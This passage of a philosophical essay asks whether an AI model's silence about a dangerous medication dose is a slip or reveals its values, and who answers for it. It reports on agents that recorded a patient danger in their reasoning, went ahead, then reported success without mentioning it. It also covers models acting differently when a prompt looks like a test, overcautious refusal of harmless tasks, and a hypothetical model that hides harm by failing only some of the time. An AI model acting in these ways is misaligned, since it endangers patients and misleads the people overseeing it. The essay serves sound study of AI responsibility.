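The clerk's question came too late to prevent anything, so the reminder test depends on what the model would have done if reminded beforehand. We can only guess what Annie would have done, but we can start a new conversation with a model, paste in the same list, add a reminder and compare the results as often as we like.

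The wording matters because a pointed question may give the model new information as well as remind it. "Is anything here dangerous?" suggests that something is wrong and that the clerk wants to hear about it. Every reminder does this to some extent, since Annie learns even from "Remember his allergy" that the allergy matters now. But Annie already knew her friend would want to hear about the peanut oil, whereas a model may have no indication that the clerk wants comments.

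We can partly separate these effects by changing the request. Asking the same question about a correct table shows whether the model can tell a dangerous dose from a safe one. We can also tell the model beforehand that it may add comments, without pointing it to the doses. If it then reports the error, it had probably been silent because it was keeping to the task. If it reports the error only after someone mentions doses, it more likely had knowledge it wasn't using. If it misses the error even when told to compare each dose with the usual range, it lacked the knowledge or couldn't apply it.

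A failure that persists after a reminder isn't a performance mistake, and a correct answer to a separate question doesn't show that a reminder would have worked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of a security test at the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model often took harmful action even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, so in those runs it had already considered whether they were real.

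### Whether models have the knowledge

Researchers who evaluate language models also distinguish competence from performance. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., 2026) defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, so good answers don't prove competence. Amaya makes the converse point about people, that a bad result doesn't disprove competence.

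According to an account by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, Haas and colleagues think that proof that a model is morally competent would probably be the best evidence that it will perform reliably at scale. That may be right, but a competent system could still fail to mention some dosing errors, just as competent adults sometimes forget allergies.

Models may have more moral competence than their ordinary answers show. MoReBench is a collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas with rubrics in which professional philosophers list the points a good analysis should cover. Frontier models did surprisingly badly when researchers scored their answers against these rubrics. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) instead asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 cases, rubrics from three frontier models captured 83.6 to 89.0% of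 the content of the philosophers' rubrics, while the same models' open-ended answers scored 68.2 to 71.9%.

Zhu and Lazar argue that an open-ended answer has to select and organise considerations, so leaving one out doesn't show that the model is incompetent. They also tested four much smaller models, whose rubrics captured 81.2 to 86.2% of the human content, almost as much as the frontier models' rubrics did, but whose open-ended answers scored only 53.5 to 58.4%. This is roughly what we would expect if the small models had most of the relevant knowledge but were worse at using it.

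We would also expect this result if rubrics are easy to match. One of the small models has only three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a long, fairly generic checklist might cover most of a philosopher's points without much insight into the case. In the 100 cases where Zhu and Lazar compared the two kinds of rubric in detail, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the human ones by more than two to one. They take these extra points as a sign of richer moral analysis, but they also suggest that the models include a wide range of points.

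Some models miss moral content even when told to look for it. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) had several models label tweets and Reddit comments for five moral themes, such as care and loyalty. Depending on the model and the dataset, they missed between 15% and 41% of the posts with any moral content, and far more when they had to identify a particular theme. A reminder to look for moral content would not have helped, because that was already the task. But a post counted as moral if even one human annotator thought so, so some of the misses may be reasonable disagreements. Recognizing an overdose is also quite a different task from finding an appeal to loyalty in a tweet.

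So a lack of knowledge is not the most likely explanation in the digoxin table case, provided the model also recognises a correct dose as safe. But these studies all use direct questions about morality, so they can't show whether a model would raise a moral concern while doing something else.

### Details that nobody has highlighted

Most written dilemmas make the moral problem easy to notice. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that writers usually leave out irrelevant details, use loaded words such as "steal", and end with a question that shows a judgement is needed. The clerk's list has none of these features. The wrong dose is one number among many, and the request is about formatting.

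Kilov and colleagues tested six models in two experiments. In the first, the models and members of the public answered questions about 12 dilemmas from earlier research, and 590 raters compared pairs of answers without being told to favour either the human or the model ones. Four models did significantly better than the humans at identifying the morally relevant features, and none did significantly worse. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and left out loaded language. On these stories, three models did significantly worse than the humans, and none did significantly better.

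Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest fall. The researchers' statistical model implies that raters would prefer its list of relevant features to the human one about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The drop is real but moderate, and part of it may come from the choice of material, since each experiment used only 12 stories and the human answers differed between the two.

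All six models are also old by now. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current systems appear to have the kind of moral perception that seemed inconceivable before capable language models. It suggests that sceptics ask a very capable model about any moral problem they like. But asking about a moral problem reveals that there is one, and Kilov and colleagues likewise asked their models to list the morally relevant features. A model could do well on both tests and still pass over the digoxin dose.

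A less conspicuous fact can also affect a model less, even if the model has worked it out correctly. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas, each with two options. Human annotators had marked which option was better for a person in the story. In one condition, the prompt stated this person's gender and ethnicity, for example "Hispanic woman". In another, the model had to work them out from a logic puzzle. The researchers compared the model's choices in both conditions with its choices when it had no such information.

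When models had to infer who the person was, they turned away more often from the option that favoured that person, by 4.4 percentage points on average. They turned toward it about as often as before. The shift remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions, so misunderstanding the puzzles doesn't explain it. The researchers call the pattern performative compliance, meaning that models behave fairly when a question looks like a test of fairness and less fairly when it doesn't.

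The study supports the idea that a model can have a fact without acting on it. It is weaker evidence of performance mistakes, because three of the models shifted in the other direction and the option that is worse for one person isn't always the wrong one. If Shafiei and colleagues are right about the cause, the explicit label triggers behaviour that the developer trained for prompts of that kind, which is closer to the explanation based on training than to forgetting.

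### A hot tub and a pregnant client

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of prompted and unprompted behaviour. It tests AI agents that operate a computer by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. In one task, an email requests a spa session for a client named Mei Lin. Her record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, but the session's page shows a hot tub at 40 °C. No page mentions the conflict, so the agent has to combine the two facts to notice it before confirming the booking.

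The researchers devised 150 conflicts like this, 34 of them about medicine or medication, and built each into several office tasks. Every task had a matching harmless version, for example with the water at 32 °C. Other versions stated the danger in a single sentence, either in the email or in the user's instruction. The researchers ran 11 models, some both with and without written reasoning, and used server logs to check what each agent had confirmed.

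General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of cases, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. They also completed more than 90% of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they could do the work. When the user stated the danger, the models took the harmful action in only 1.1% to 22.0% of cases.

The researchers also gave one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general one-sentence reminder to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting. The table shows how often this model carried out the harmful action.

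| What the agent was told | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about danger | 78% | 52% |
| Check for anything unsafe | 56% | 28% |
| The specific danger, in the email | 58% | 18% |
| The specific danger, in the user's instruction | 7% | 2% |

The general reminder contained no new facts about Mei or the hot tub, so it is the closest of these to a pure reminder. It prevented about 28% of the harmful actions when the agent didn't use reasoning and 43% when it did. The failures it prevented are good candidates for performance mistakes, although the agent may also have inferred from the reminder that the user cared more about safety than about finishing the task.

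Stating the danger prevented over 90% of the harmful actions, but a user who states it has combined the facts for the agent. Without this help, the agent is like the Annie who remembers the allergy but never connects it with the oil in her hand, and it was unclear whether she needed a reminder or new information. The result therefore shows that the agents could act on a warning, but it doesn't show that they already knew of the danger.

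### Asking at the last moment

A general reminder at the start of a task might fail just because it comes too early. Advance warnings didn't stop Mehserle from confusing his gun with his taser. So Zhou and colleagues tried asking a question at the moment of action. They replayed DeepSeek's runs up to the page where the next click would confirm the booking, and split each run into two copies. DeepSeek continued one copy as before, but in the other it first had to answer whether the action on the page should go ahead as it stood.

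The question's effect depended on where the fact about the person was. When it was in the record on the agent's screen, the agents said to stop in 29 to 45% of the harmful cases, and harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When it was in an email the agent had read earlier, they said to stop in only 2 to 14%. Overall, the question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 with it, which on its own seems to count against the view that a timely reminder would have prevented the failure.

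The experiment's design suggests a reason. The agents saw the text of emails and records only in screenshots, and at each step they had just the current screenshot and the previous two. By the time an agent reached the confirmation page, the email would usually have dropped out, and the agent would have known about Mei's pregnancy only if it had written this down in an earlier reply. The allergy was still in Annie's memory when she reached for the oil, so a reminder could have brought it to mind, but an agent with neither the email nor a note of it had nothing to be reminded of.

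This may also help explain why the same warning worked so much better in the user's instruction than in the email, since the instruction stays in front of the agent throughout the task while a screenshot disappears. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the channel, because it remained when the user's instruction quoted the email's sender.

The digoxin example doesn't have this complication. The clerk's message contains the whole list, and the model still has that message when it writes the table. If the model leaves out a warning, the reason isn't that it no longer has the dose.

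### Writing the danger down and going ahead

To test whether the agents could recognise the dangers, Zhou and colleagues showed the models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models said to stop on 90 to 97% of the harmful tasks and on only 9 to 15% of the harmless twins. When acting as agents, they had carried out 18 to 51% of the harmful actions, and in 81 to 89% of those cases they now said to stop. These cases resemble the clerk's, and the low rate of stopping on the harmless twins suggests that the models were not just guessing.

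The agents often identified the danger in their written reasoning and acted anyway, which suggests something other than a failure to use what they knew. One agent noted that the MRI scan it was booking was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker and called this a potential safety issue, but it still confirmed the booking. A later version of DeepSeek's model spelled out the conflict in 81 to 87% of its harmful runs, compared with 62% for Qwen3.8-Max and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The agents usually then reported success without mentioning the danger to the user.

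The danger appeared in what these agents wrote, so at least in that sense they noticed it and said nothing. A reminder would only have repeated what they had already written, so most of these failures aren't performance mistakes. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning, at most about a third of the harmful runs contained no statement of the conflict. Knowledge that never became active could explain those runs, but not the rest.

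This is less certain because other language models did the classifying, and because what a model writes before acting may not be what drives the action. The agents also didn't receive their own earlier reasoning at later steps, so an agent that wrote down the danger while filling in the form could have had no record of it when it clicked "confirm" a few steps later. That would be closer to forgetting than to ignoring a warning. To tell these apart, we would need to know how many of the agents wrote the warning immediately before they confirmed.

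In nearly 99% of the harmful runs without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never mentioned the fact about the person, although a model that writes little before acting has few chances to mention anything. It is also less clear that models in this mode had the knowledge. When asked about the pages, they said to stop on 62 to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38 to 44% of the harmless ones. They usually reported the recorded facts correctly but were poor at working out what followed from them.

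Before going ahead, the models had often written down the dangers they clearly recognised, and it was doubtful that they could reliably recognise the ones they didn't mention. Both groups of failures include some performance mistakes, but fewer than a simple comparison of prompted and unprompted behaviour would suggest.

### Keeping to the task

None of the agents were told to keep quiet. A typical instruction was to handle the request in a colleague's latest email and reply when it was done, which left the agent free to give a warning. Still, a developer may have trained a model to finish whatever it starts, and this could produce the same silence without an explicit instruction.

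A further experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the agents also fail when no danger is involved. They replaced 47 of the safety limits with limits on spending or entitlement. For instance, a requirement that a traveller stay below 2,500 metres became a requirement that tours cost no more than £250. When the new limits appeared only on screen, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke them in every case without reasoning and in 92.6% of cases with it. It broke the corresponding safety limits in 82.3% of cases without reasoning and 52.6% with it. The model was therefore generally bad at applying limits it had read on screen, though danger seems to have made some difference when it reasoned first.

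This is compatible with both unused knowledge and a trained tendency to complete tasks. Giving an agent explicit permission to stop or comment, without mentioning danger, would help distinguish these explanations. The general safety reminder doesn't, because it both changes the task and points the agent toward the danger.

Another study used tasks closer in form to the clerk's request. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports experiments in which nine frontier models received harmful material as part of a harmless task. The models were markedly easier to get harmful output from when they relied only on what the user had supplied. The researchers compare this with the behavior of a moral person, who would judge the material as well as the task. Models apparently pay more attention to whether a request is acceptable than to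 the material they are processing.

This gives some support to the idea that a model might treat the medication list as mere text to rearrange. But the study concerns a different harm. A model that reworks dangerous material for a user may help spread it, so it could be right to refuse. The clerk's request is proper, and the model should make the table and point out the dose.

The most capable models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol, carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of cases, far less often than the others. Some of this caution was indiscriminate. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided every harmful action but also stopped on about a fifth of the harmless tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol at its high reasoning setting usually ran out of steps before finishing anything. But at its low setting, GPT-6.1-sol completed 83.6% of the harmless tasks and went ahead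 with 3.6% of the harmful ones (about 16 out of 450). It carried out none of the harmful tasks when the user stated the danger.

In these experiments, those 16 or so failures may be the closest match to a human slip. The model usually caught dangers of this kind, had no general habit of ignoring them, and stopped once warned. We would still need to check that a mere reminder was enough and that the model hadn't written the danger down before going ahead.

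### One silence or many

A clerk who once sees an AI leave the digoxin error unmentioned can't tell whether this was an exception. Models often respond differently to the same situation, and small changes in wording can greatly affect their responses. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine frontier models in three simulated jobs, such as monitoring a chemical plant for leaks. They worded each situation five ways and ran each version 100 times. In the most extreme case, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by 99 percentage points.

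The researchers deliberately chose dilemmas in which either option was defensible, so answers about a tenfold overdose might vary less. But the variation is large enough that one silence followed by one correct answer is weak evidence of anything. The clerk also worded the second question differently, which alone might have made some difference.

Suppose we ran the clerk's request 100 times in several wordings, and the model failed to mention the dose in 4 of them. It would be reasonable to call these failures performance mistakes, as far as knowledge is concerned, if a brief reminder to check the doses nearly eliminated them and the model's reasoning in those 4 runs never touched on the dose. If it failed to mention the dose in 96 runs, silence would be its normal way of handling such requests, even if the same reminder worked every time, just as a cook who forgot the allergies of 96 guests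 out of 100 would not merely be slipping. We would then have to ask what the silence shows about the model's values.

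## What an AI's lapse shows about its values and who answers for it

When Annie used the peanut oil, she went against her own plan. To judge whether a model's silence is the same kind of mistake, we need to know what the model usually does in similar cases.

### Occasional and regular silence

Suppose we give two models the clerk's medication list 100 times each. Model A points out the dangerous dose in 96 runs and Model B in only 2, although both always identify the dose as dangerous when asked about it.

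Model A's four silences look like slips because it normally speaks up with the same list, whereas Model B is normally silent.

A person can fail nearly every time and still care. A man with severe amnesia may miss almost every appointment with a daughter he loves. His failures aren't performance mistakes, because he has lost the ability to remember, which is part of the competence. Model B could be like him if it can recognise an overdose but almost never checks for one unprompted. So the frequency of its silence is a good reason to deny that it is merely slipping, but doesn't show that its values are bad.

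Model B has a settled disposition to stay silent, but this describes only its behaviour. It places a low priority on warning people only if it detects the error and still says nothing. If Model B regularly wrote in its reasoning that the dose could kill someone and then left this out of its answer, "low priority" would be a natural description. That would be so even if the model was just keeping to its task, because it would still be putting the task before the patient.

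Changing the stakes can provide further evidence. Libert and colleagues varied the price of an upgrade in a simulated support job, where a model had to decide whether to recommend it to a confused elderly customer who had already declined one because of the cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs when the fee was trivial, but in only 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their behaviour. The possible harm to the customer evidently affected what Claude did, whether or not anything like concern caused this. If Model B stayed silent about a slightly high vitamin dose but usually reported lethal doses of other drugs, it would also be responding to harm, and we would need another explanation for its silence about digoxin.

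Whether a low priority in this sense is a fault in a model's values depends on what valuing something requires. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, say that an agent does not care about something unless it desires that thing for its own sake. On one common theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one represents as likely to bring it about. A model that detects lethal errors but hardly ever reports them seems to lack a strong desire of this kind to protect patients.

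Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defend another theory, which identifies such desires with the workings of a learning system that strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. This fits a model while its developer is training it with rewards, but less well afterwards, because a chatbot typically doesn't keep learning this way as people use it.

### Random and systematic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure how consistent a model's errors are. They ask whether future AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. To find out, they use a standard formula from statistics:

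error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers calculate the share of error due to variance.

We can apply the formula to the medication list by scoring a warning as 1 and silence as 0, with 1 as the right answer. Model A's average is 0.96, so its bias is 0.04.

| | Model A | Model B |
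|---|---|---|
| Warnings in 100 runs | 96 | 2 |
| Systematic error (bias²) | 0.0016 | 0.9604 |
| Random error (variance) | 0.0384 | 0.0196 |
| Total error | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Random share of the error | 96% | 2% |

The random share always equals the rate of warnings. If a model warns with probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and its total error is 1 − *p*, and dividing the variance by the total error gives *p*. For a yes-or-no question like this one, the calculation therefore adds nothing to a simple count of warnings.

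It does help explain which remedies will work. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from a model reduced variance but left bias unchanged. If we ran Model A three times and took the majority answer, it would miss the dose in about 0.5% of cases instead of 4%. The same procedure would make Model B silent about 99.9% of the time.

The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones.

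Whether an AI's error is random or systematic is not enough to tell us if it is a slip or reveals the AI's values. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, points out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, not because it is inclined to do the wrong thing. Human slips can be systematic too. Someone who has just moved house may drive to the old address every evening for a week because the habit is strong, even if she prefers the new house.

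Random errors can serve a goal. A reader of the critique points out that the best strategy in many games is to vary one's moves at random, as when a poker player bluffs only some of the time. A model trying to do harm without being caught might likewise withhold a warning in only 4% of cases. Nothing suggests that Model A is doing this, but the variance in its behavior couldn't rule it out.

The critique also objects that the random share of error doesn't reflect the total amount of error. A model could have very little error, nearly all of it random, and still pursue goals that conflict with ours. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that low bias would still be a much better position. That seems right if the bias concerns the behaviour we are worried about. But in another reply, the research team conceded that some of their writing had overstated the implications, and suggested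 "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined right answer, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

Their division of bias into two parts is more useful here. A model may depart from the objective its developer trained it on, or that objective may differ from what the developer intended. If Model B's developer wanted a helpful assistant but rewarded the model for adding nothing, the training would have encouraged its silence, and the mistake would be the developer's.

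Whether a lapse counts as random also depends on what we hold fixed. Suppose we had used 25 wordings of the clerk's request, four times each, and all four of Model A's silences came from the same wording. It would warn 96% of the time overall but never in response to that wording. This could still resemble a human slip, since particular cues trigger human slips too.

Libert and colleagues raise a deeper doubt about whether models can slip at all. Their models' behaviour changed so much with the wording that they consider two explanations. A model may have an underlying policy that it follows imperfectly, or it may have no such policy. If it has none, Model A's silences weren't slips, because there was no policy to depart from. Its 96 warnings favour the view that it has a policy, especially if they came in response to many different wordings.

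### Looking for an excuse

Only someone who could be to blame needs an excuse. If a model could be to blame, the next question is whether it would have the same claims to leniency as a person who forgets.

We are lenient with people partly because they can attend to only a few things at once. A model doesn't get tired or worry about a sick child, and the clerk's whole message remains available to it. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, accuracy was about the same and only the consistency of the errors differed, so their results don't clearly show that long reasoning overloads models in a similar way. The office agents that lost track of an email after a few screenshots are more like a person with too much to remember. None of this would excuse a model for missing one dose in a short list.

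The parallel between the AI and a person is clearer for good will shown on other occasions. Model A's 96 warnings count in its favour, much as the errands Randy remembers count in his. The runs are separate conversations, but the same trained model produces them all, so they are evidence about a single set of dispositions.

This evidence may not apply far beyond similar tasks. Libert and colleagues scored models for consistency, for responding sensibly to changes in the stakes, and for choosing correctly when everyone involved agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 when monitoring a chemical leak but only 0.21 when answering a bank customer's questions about data. People's behavior also varies by setting, but we would be surprised if a conscientious colleague stopped being conscientious whenever the work involved banking.

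The capacity for guilt and repair is the hardest to find in a model. If the clerk points out the error, a chatbot will probably apologise and correct the table. Annie would also remember the hospital and leave a note by the stove next time. Unless the chatbot can store a record of what happened, or its developer changes the model, it will be just as likely to stay silent again in its next conversation.

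Guilt also seems to involve feeling bad, and we have no good evidence that current models feel anything. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent needn't have feelings. In other work, Semler imagines future systems that respond to moral reasons but have no felt emotions. Such a system might accept that it had wronged someone and try to make amends. The patient might care less about whether we called this guilt than about whether it made the next overdose less likely.

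### Whether AI systems are exempt

Many philosophers would say that a model needs no excuse because it is exempt from blame, as a small child is. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends this view for current language models. He argues that only an agent who can make commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent's thoughts must mean something to the agent itself, not just to people who interpret them, and the agent must be able to regard its actions as its own. He says that a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, not mistaken. If models are like thermometers, Model A's silences aren't performance mistakes in the full sense, since nobody made a mistake.

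Keshet adds that a model produces text by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next word fragment and picking one, often partly at random. The same request can therefore lead to a warning one day and no warning the next without the model having chosen differently, which is a good reason not to treat variation between runs as a series of decisions.

It is a weaker argument against agency in general, because random noise also seems to affect which of Fei's answers are wrong, and we don't conclude that she isn't an agent. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will*, agrees with Keshet that unpredictability isn't what matters. List asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent with intentions, alternatives and control over what it does. A complete description of how the system works at a lower level needn't settle this.

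Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says models learn by predicting the next fragment of existing text, and that random sampling plays no part in training. But developers also train reasoning models by having them generate their own answers and rewarding the good ones. Although this doesn't prove that the models understand anything, it means we can't infer what they lack from next-word prediction alone. The exemption therefore has to rest on Keshet's more disputed claims about meaning and ownership.

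Semler, by contrast, argues that consciousness isn't necessary for acting, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons or understanding morality. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, even if having that belief doesn't feel like anything. If Semler is right, a lack of consciousness alone doesn't exempt AI systems from responsibility. But Semler doesn't claim that existing systems have moral concepts, so the argument doesn't settle whether any current chatbot is responsible for what it does.

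*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, suggesting that current language models already respond to reasons to some degree, and that a weak form of this capacity is enough. Model B shows why a weak standard may be too easy to meet. It identifies the danger whenever someone asks, and it warns the clerk unprompted in two of 100 runs, so it responds at least sometimes to the reason for giving a warning. It would be odd if that made it a fitting target of resentment. Fischer and Ravizza set a stricter standard, and even they had in mind human beings, who meet many other conditions for responsibility.

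Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems, including ones that exist or probably soon will, can be blameworthy. They imagine Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit. Tesber detects a man lying in a narrow lane, calculates that stopping would cause a delay and that nobody would find out, and runs him over. They think Tesber shows a complete lack of concern for the man, just as a human driver who did this would.

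However, they defend blame only in what philosophers call the attributability sense, which means judging an agent negatively and disapproving of what it did. This doesn't require resentment or an obligation to answer for the act. One could therefore accept everything they say about Tesber and still think it exempt from blame in the accountability sense. They mention that Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King think resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses to some decision-making algorithms, but don't defend this view themselves.

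Tesber also hasn't forgotten anything. It resembles an agent that writes down a danger and goes ahead, not Model A. Altehenger and colleagues base blame on a lack of good will, so their theory gives no reason to blame a system for a silence that isn't due to such a lack. A genuine lapse could therefore be blameless even on a theory that makes AI systems blameworthy for callousness.

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, give a practical reason for blaming AI systems, which is that blame can change behaviour and express a commitment to moral standards. Blame can hardly hurt a machine, so one of the usual reasons for withholding it doesn't apply. But as they recognise, a reason to blame something doesn't show that it is blameworthy. And scolding a chatbot will improve its later conversations only if the complaint reaches someone who can change the chatbot.

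### Criticism without blame

Even if current AI systems are exempt from blame, we can still criticise what they do. In *The Case against Non-Moral Blame*, Matheson and Milam distinguish blaming people from grading their performance or being displeased with it. They compare a NASA scientist who carelessly miscalculates the path of a dangerous asteroid with a student who makes the same error in a physics exam. We may blame the scientist for endangering everyone on Earth, but we should only mark the student down.

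They aren't writing about AI, and their argument alone wouldn't show that grading is the right response to a model's silence. A wrong dose of digoxin can kill someone, so the failure is closer to the scientist's than to the student's. If it is still wrong to blame the model, it must be because the model can't have obligations in the way the scientist does. The view that we should criticize only the model's performance therefore depends on the case for exemption.

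Such criticism can still use moral standards. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) asks whether AI systems reliably behave as a human moral agent would, leaving open whether they are moral agents. This behavior includes responding to morally relevant facts, being open to correction and giving people satisfactory explanations. By this standard, we can say Model A should have mentioned the dose and Model B is unfit for clinical use, without resenting either. Freire and colleagues similarly use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but has no moral responsibility.

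This seems the most defensible response for current models. Semler and Altehenger et al. each make a serious case that machines could be responsible in some sense, but neither argues that it is fitting to resent today's chatbots. We also lose little by withholding resentment, because we can still test a model, complain about it or stop using it. The main danger is that people will act as if nobody has to answer for a failure just because nobody resents it.

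### Four thousand foreseeable lapses

Suppose a model overlooks a dangerous dose 0.4% of the time, which was Fei's error rate. A clerk who uses it once has no more warning of a lapse than Annie had. But if the model handles a million lists with dangerous errors, we should expect it to miss about 4,000 of them. At Model A's rate of 4%, it would miss about 40,000. A developer who knows the rate can predict roughly how many lists will be affected, even though nobody can predict which ones.

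Blame is much easier to justify when a developer has measured an AI's error rate. Rudy-Hiller excuses people who slip because they typically don't know that their memory is about to fail, but this developer knows about the risk and may also know how to reduce it. Even a voluntarist, who would not blame Annie, can blame someone who knowingly releases a system without reasonable precautions.

Philosophers worry that AI creates responsibility gaps, in which a system causes harm and nobody had enough knowledge or control to be responsible for it. Such a gap may exist when a model fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. A gap is much less likely when the developer knew the model's error rate, because the developer can be responsible for a failure without foreseeing the particular conversation in which it happens.

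A developer can know a model's failure rate only after enough testing. If the model has a 0.4% chance of failing on each run, 100 independent tests have about a 67% chance of revealing no failures. With 1,000 tests, that chance falls to about 1.8%. A hundred tests might be enough for a tool that a few people use to sort recipes, but not for one that will process medication lists across a country. A developer who tests too little may honestly believe that the model never misses a dose, but this ignorance could itself be culpable.

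A developer who foresees lapses isn't automatically at fault either, since every method of checking doses misses some errors. Suppose one list in 100 contains a dangerous error, so the million lists with dangerous errors come from 100 million in total. A second automatic check might catch 90% of the 4,000 missed errors, or 3,600. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the 99 million safe lists, it would produce 990,000 false alarms, or 275 for each extra error it caught. Clinics might start ignoring the warnings. A developer could reasonably reject this check and look for a more accurate one, but rejecting a cheap check that caused few false alarms would be harder to defend.

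The organisation that deploys the model can take other precautions. For example, a clinic that knows its clerks will paste in medication lists can instruct the model to compare every dose with the usual range, and have a pharmacist review the results. If it instead tells the model to return only the table, it may be responsible when the model doesn't mention a wrong dose, an omission the developer tried to prevent. The clerk is usually less able to catch the error, because someone who could spot the wrong dose wouldn't need the warning. Some legal scholars would place liability on whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that this may not be the user.

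Several people can be at fault for the same silence, and blaming one needn't excuse the others. In practice, though, people may blame the machine and not the humans behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier experiment based on publicised AI failures. When a story involved a moral violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but no more to the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

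The people who develop a model can also make performance mistakes. An engineer might know that every new version has to pass the dosage test, intend to run it, and forget because she is busy with another problem on release day. She is in the same position as Annie, so theories that disagree about Annie will disagree about her. Her employer has less excuse than either of them if it could easily have blocked the release until someone ran the test.
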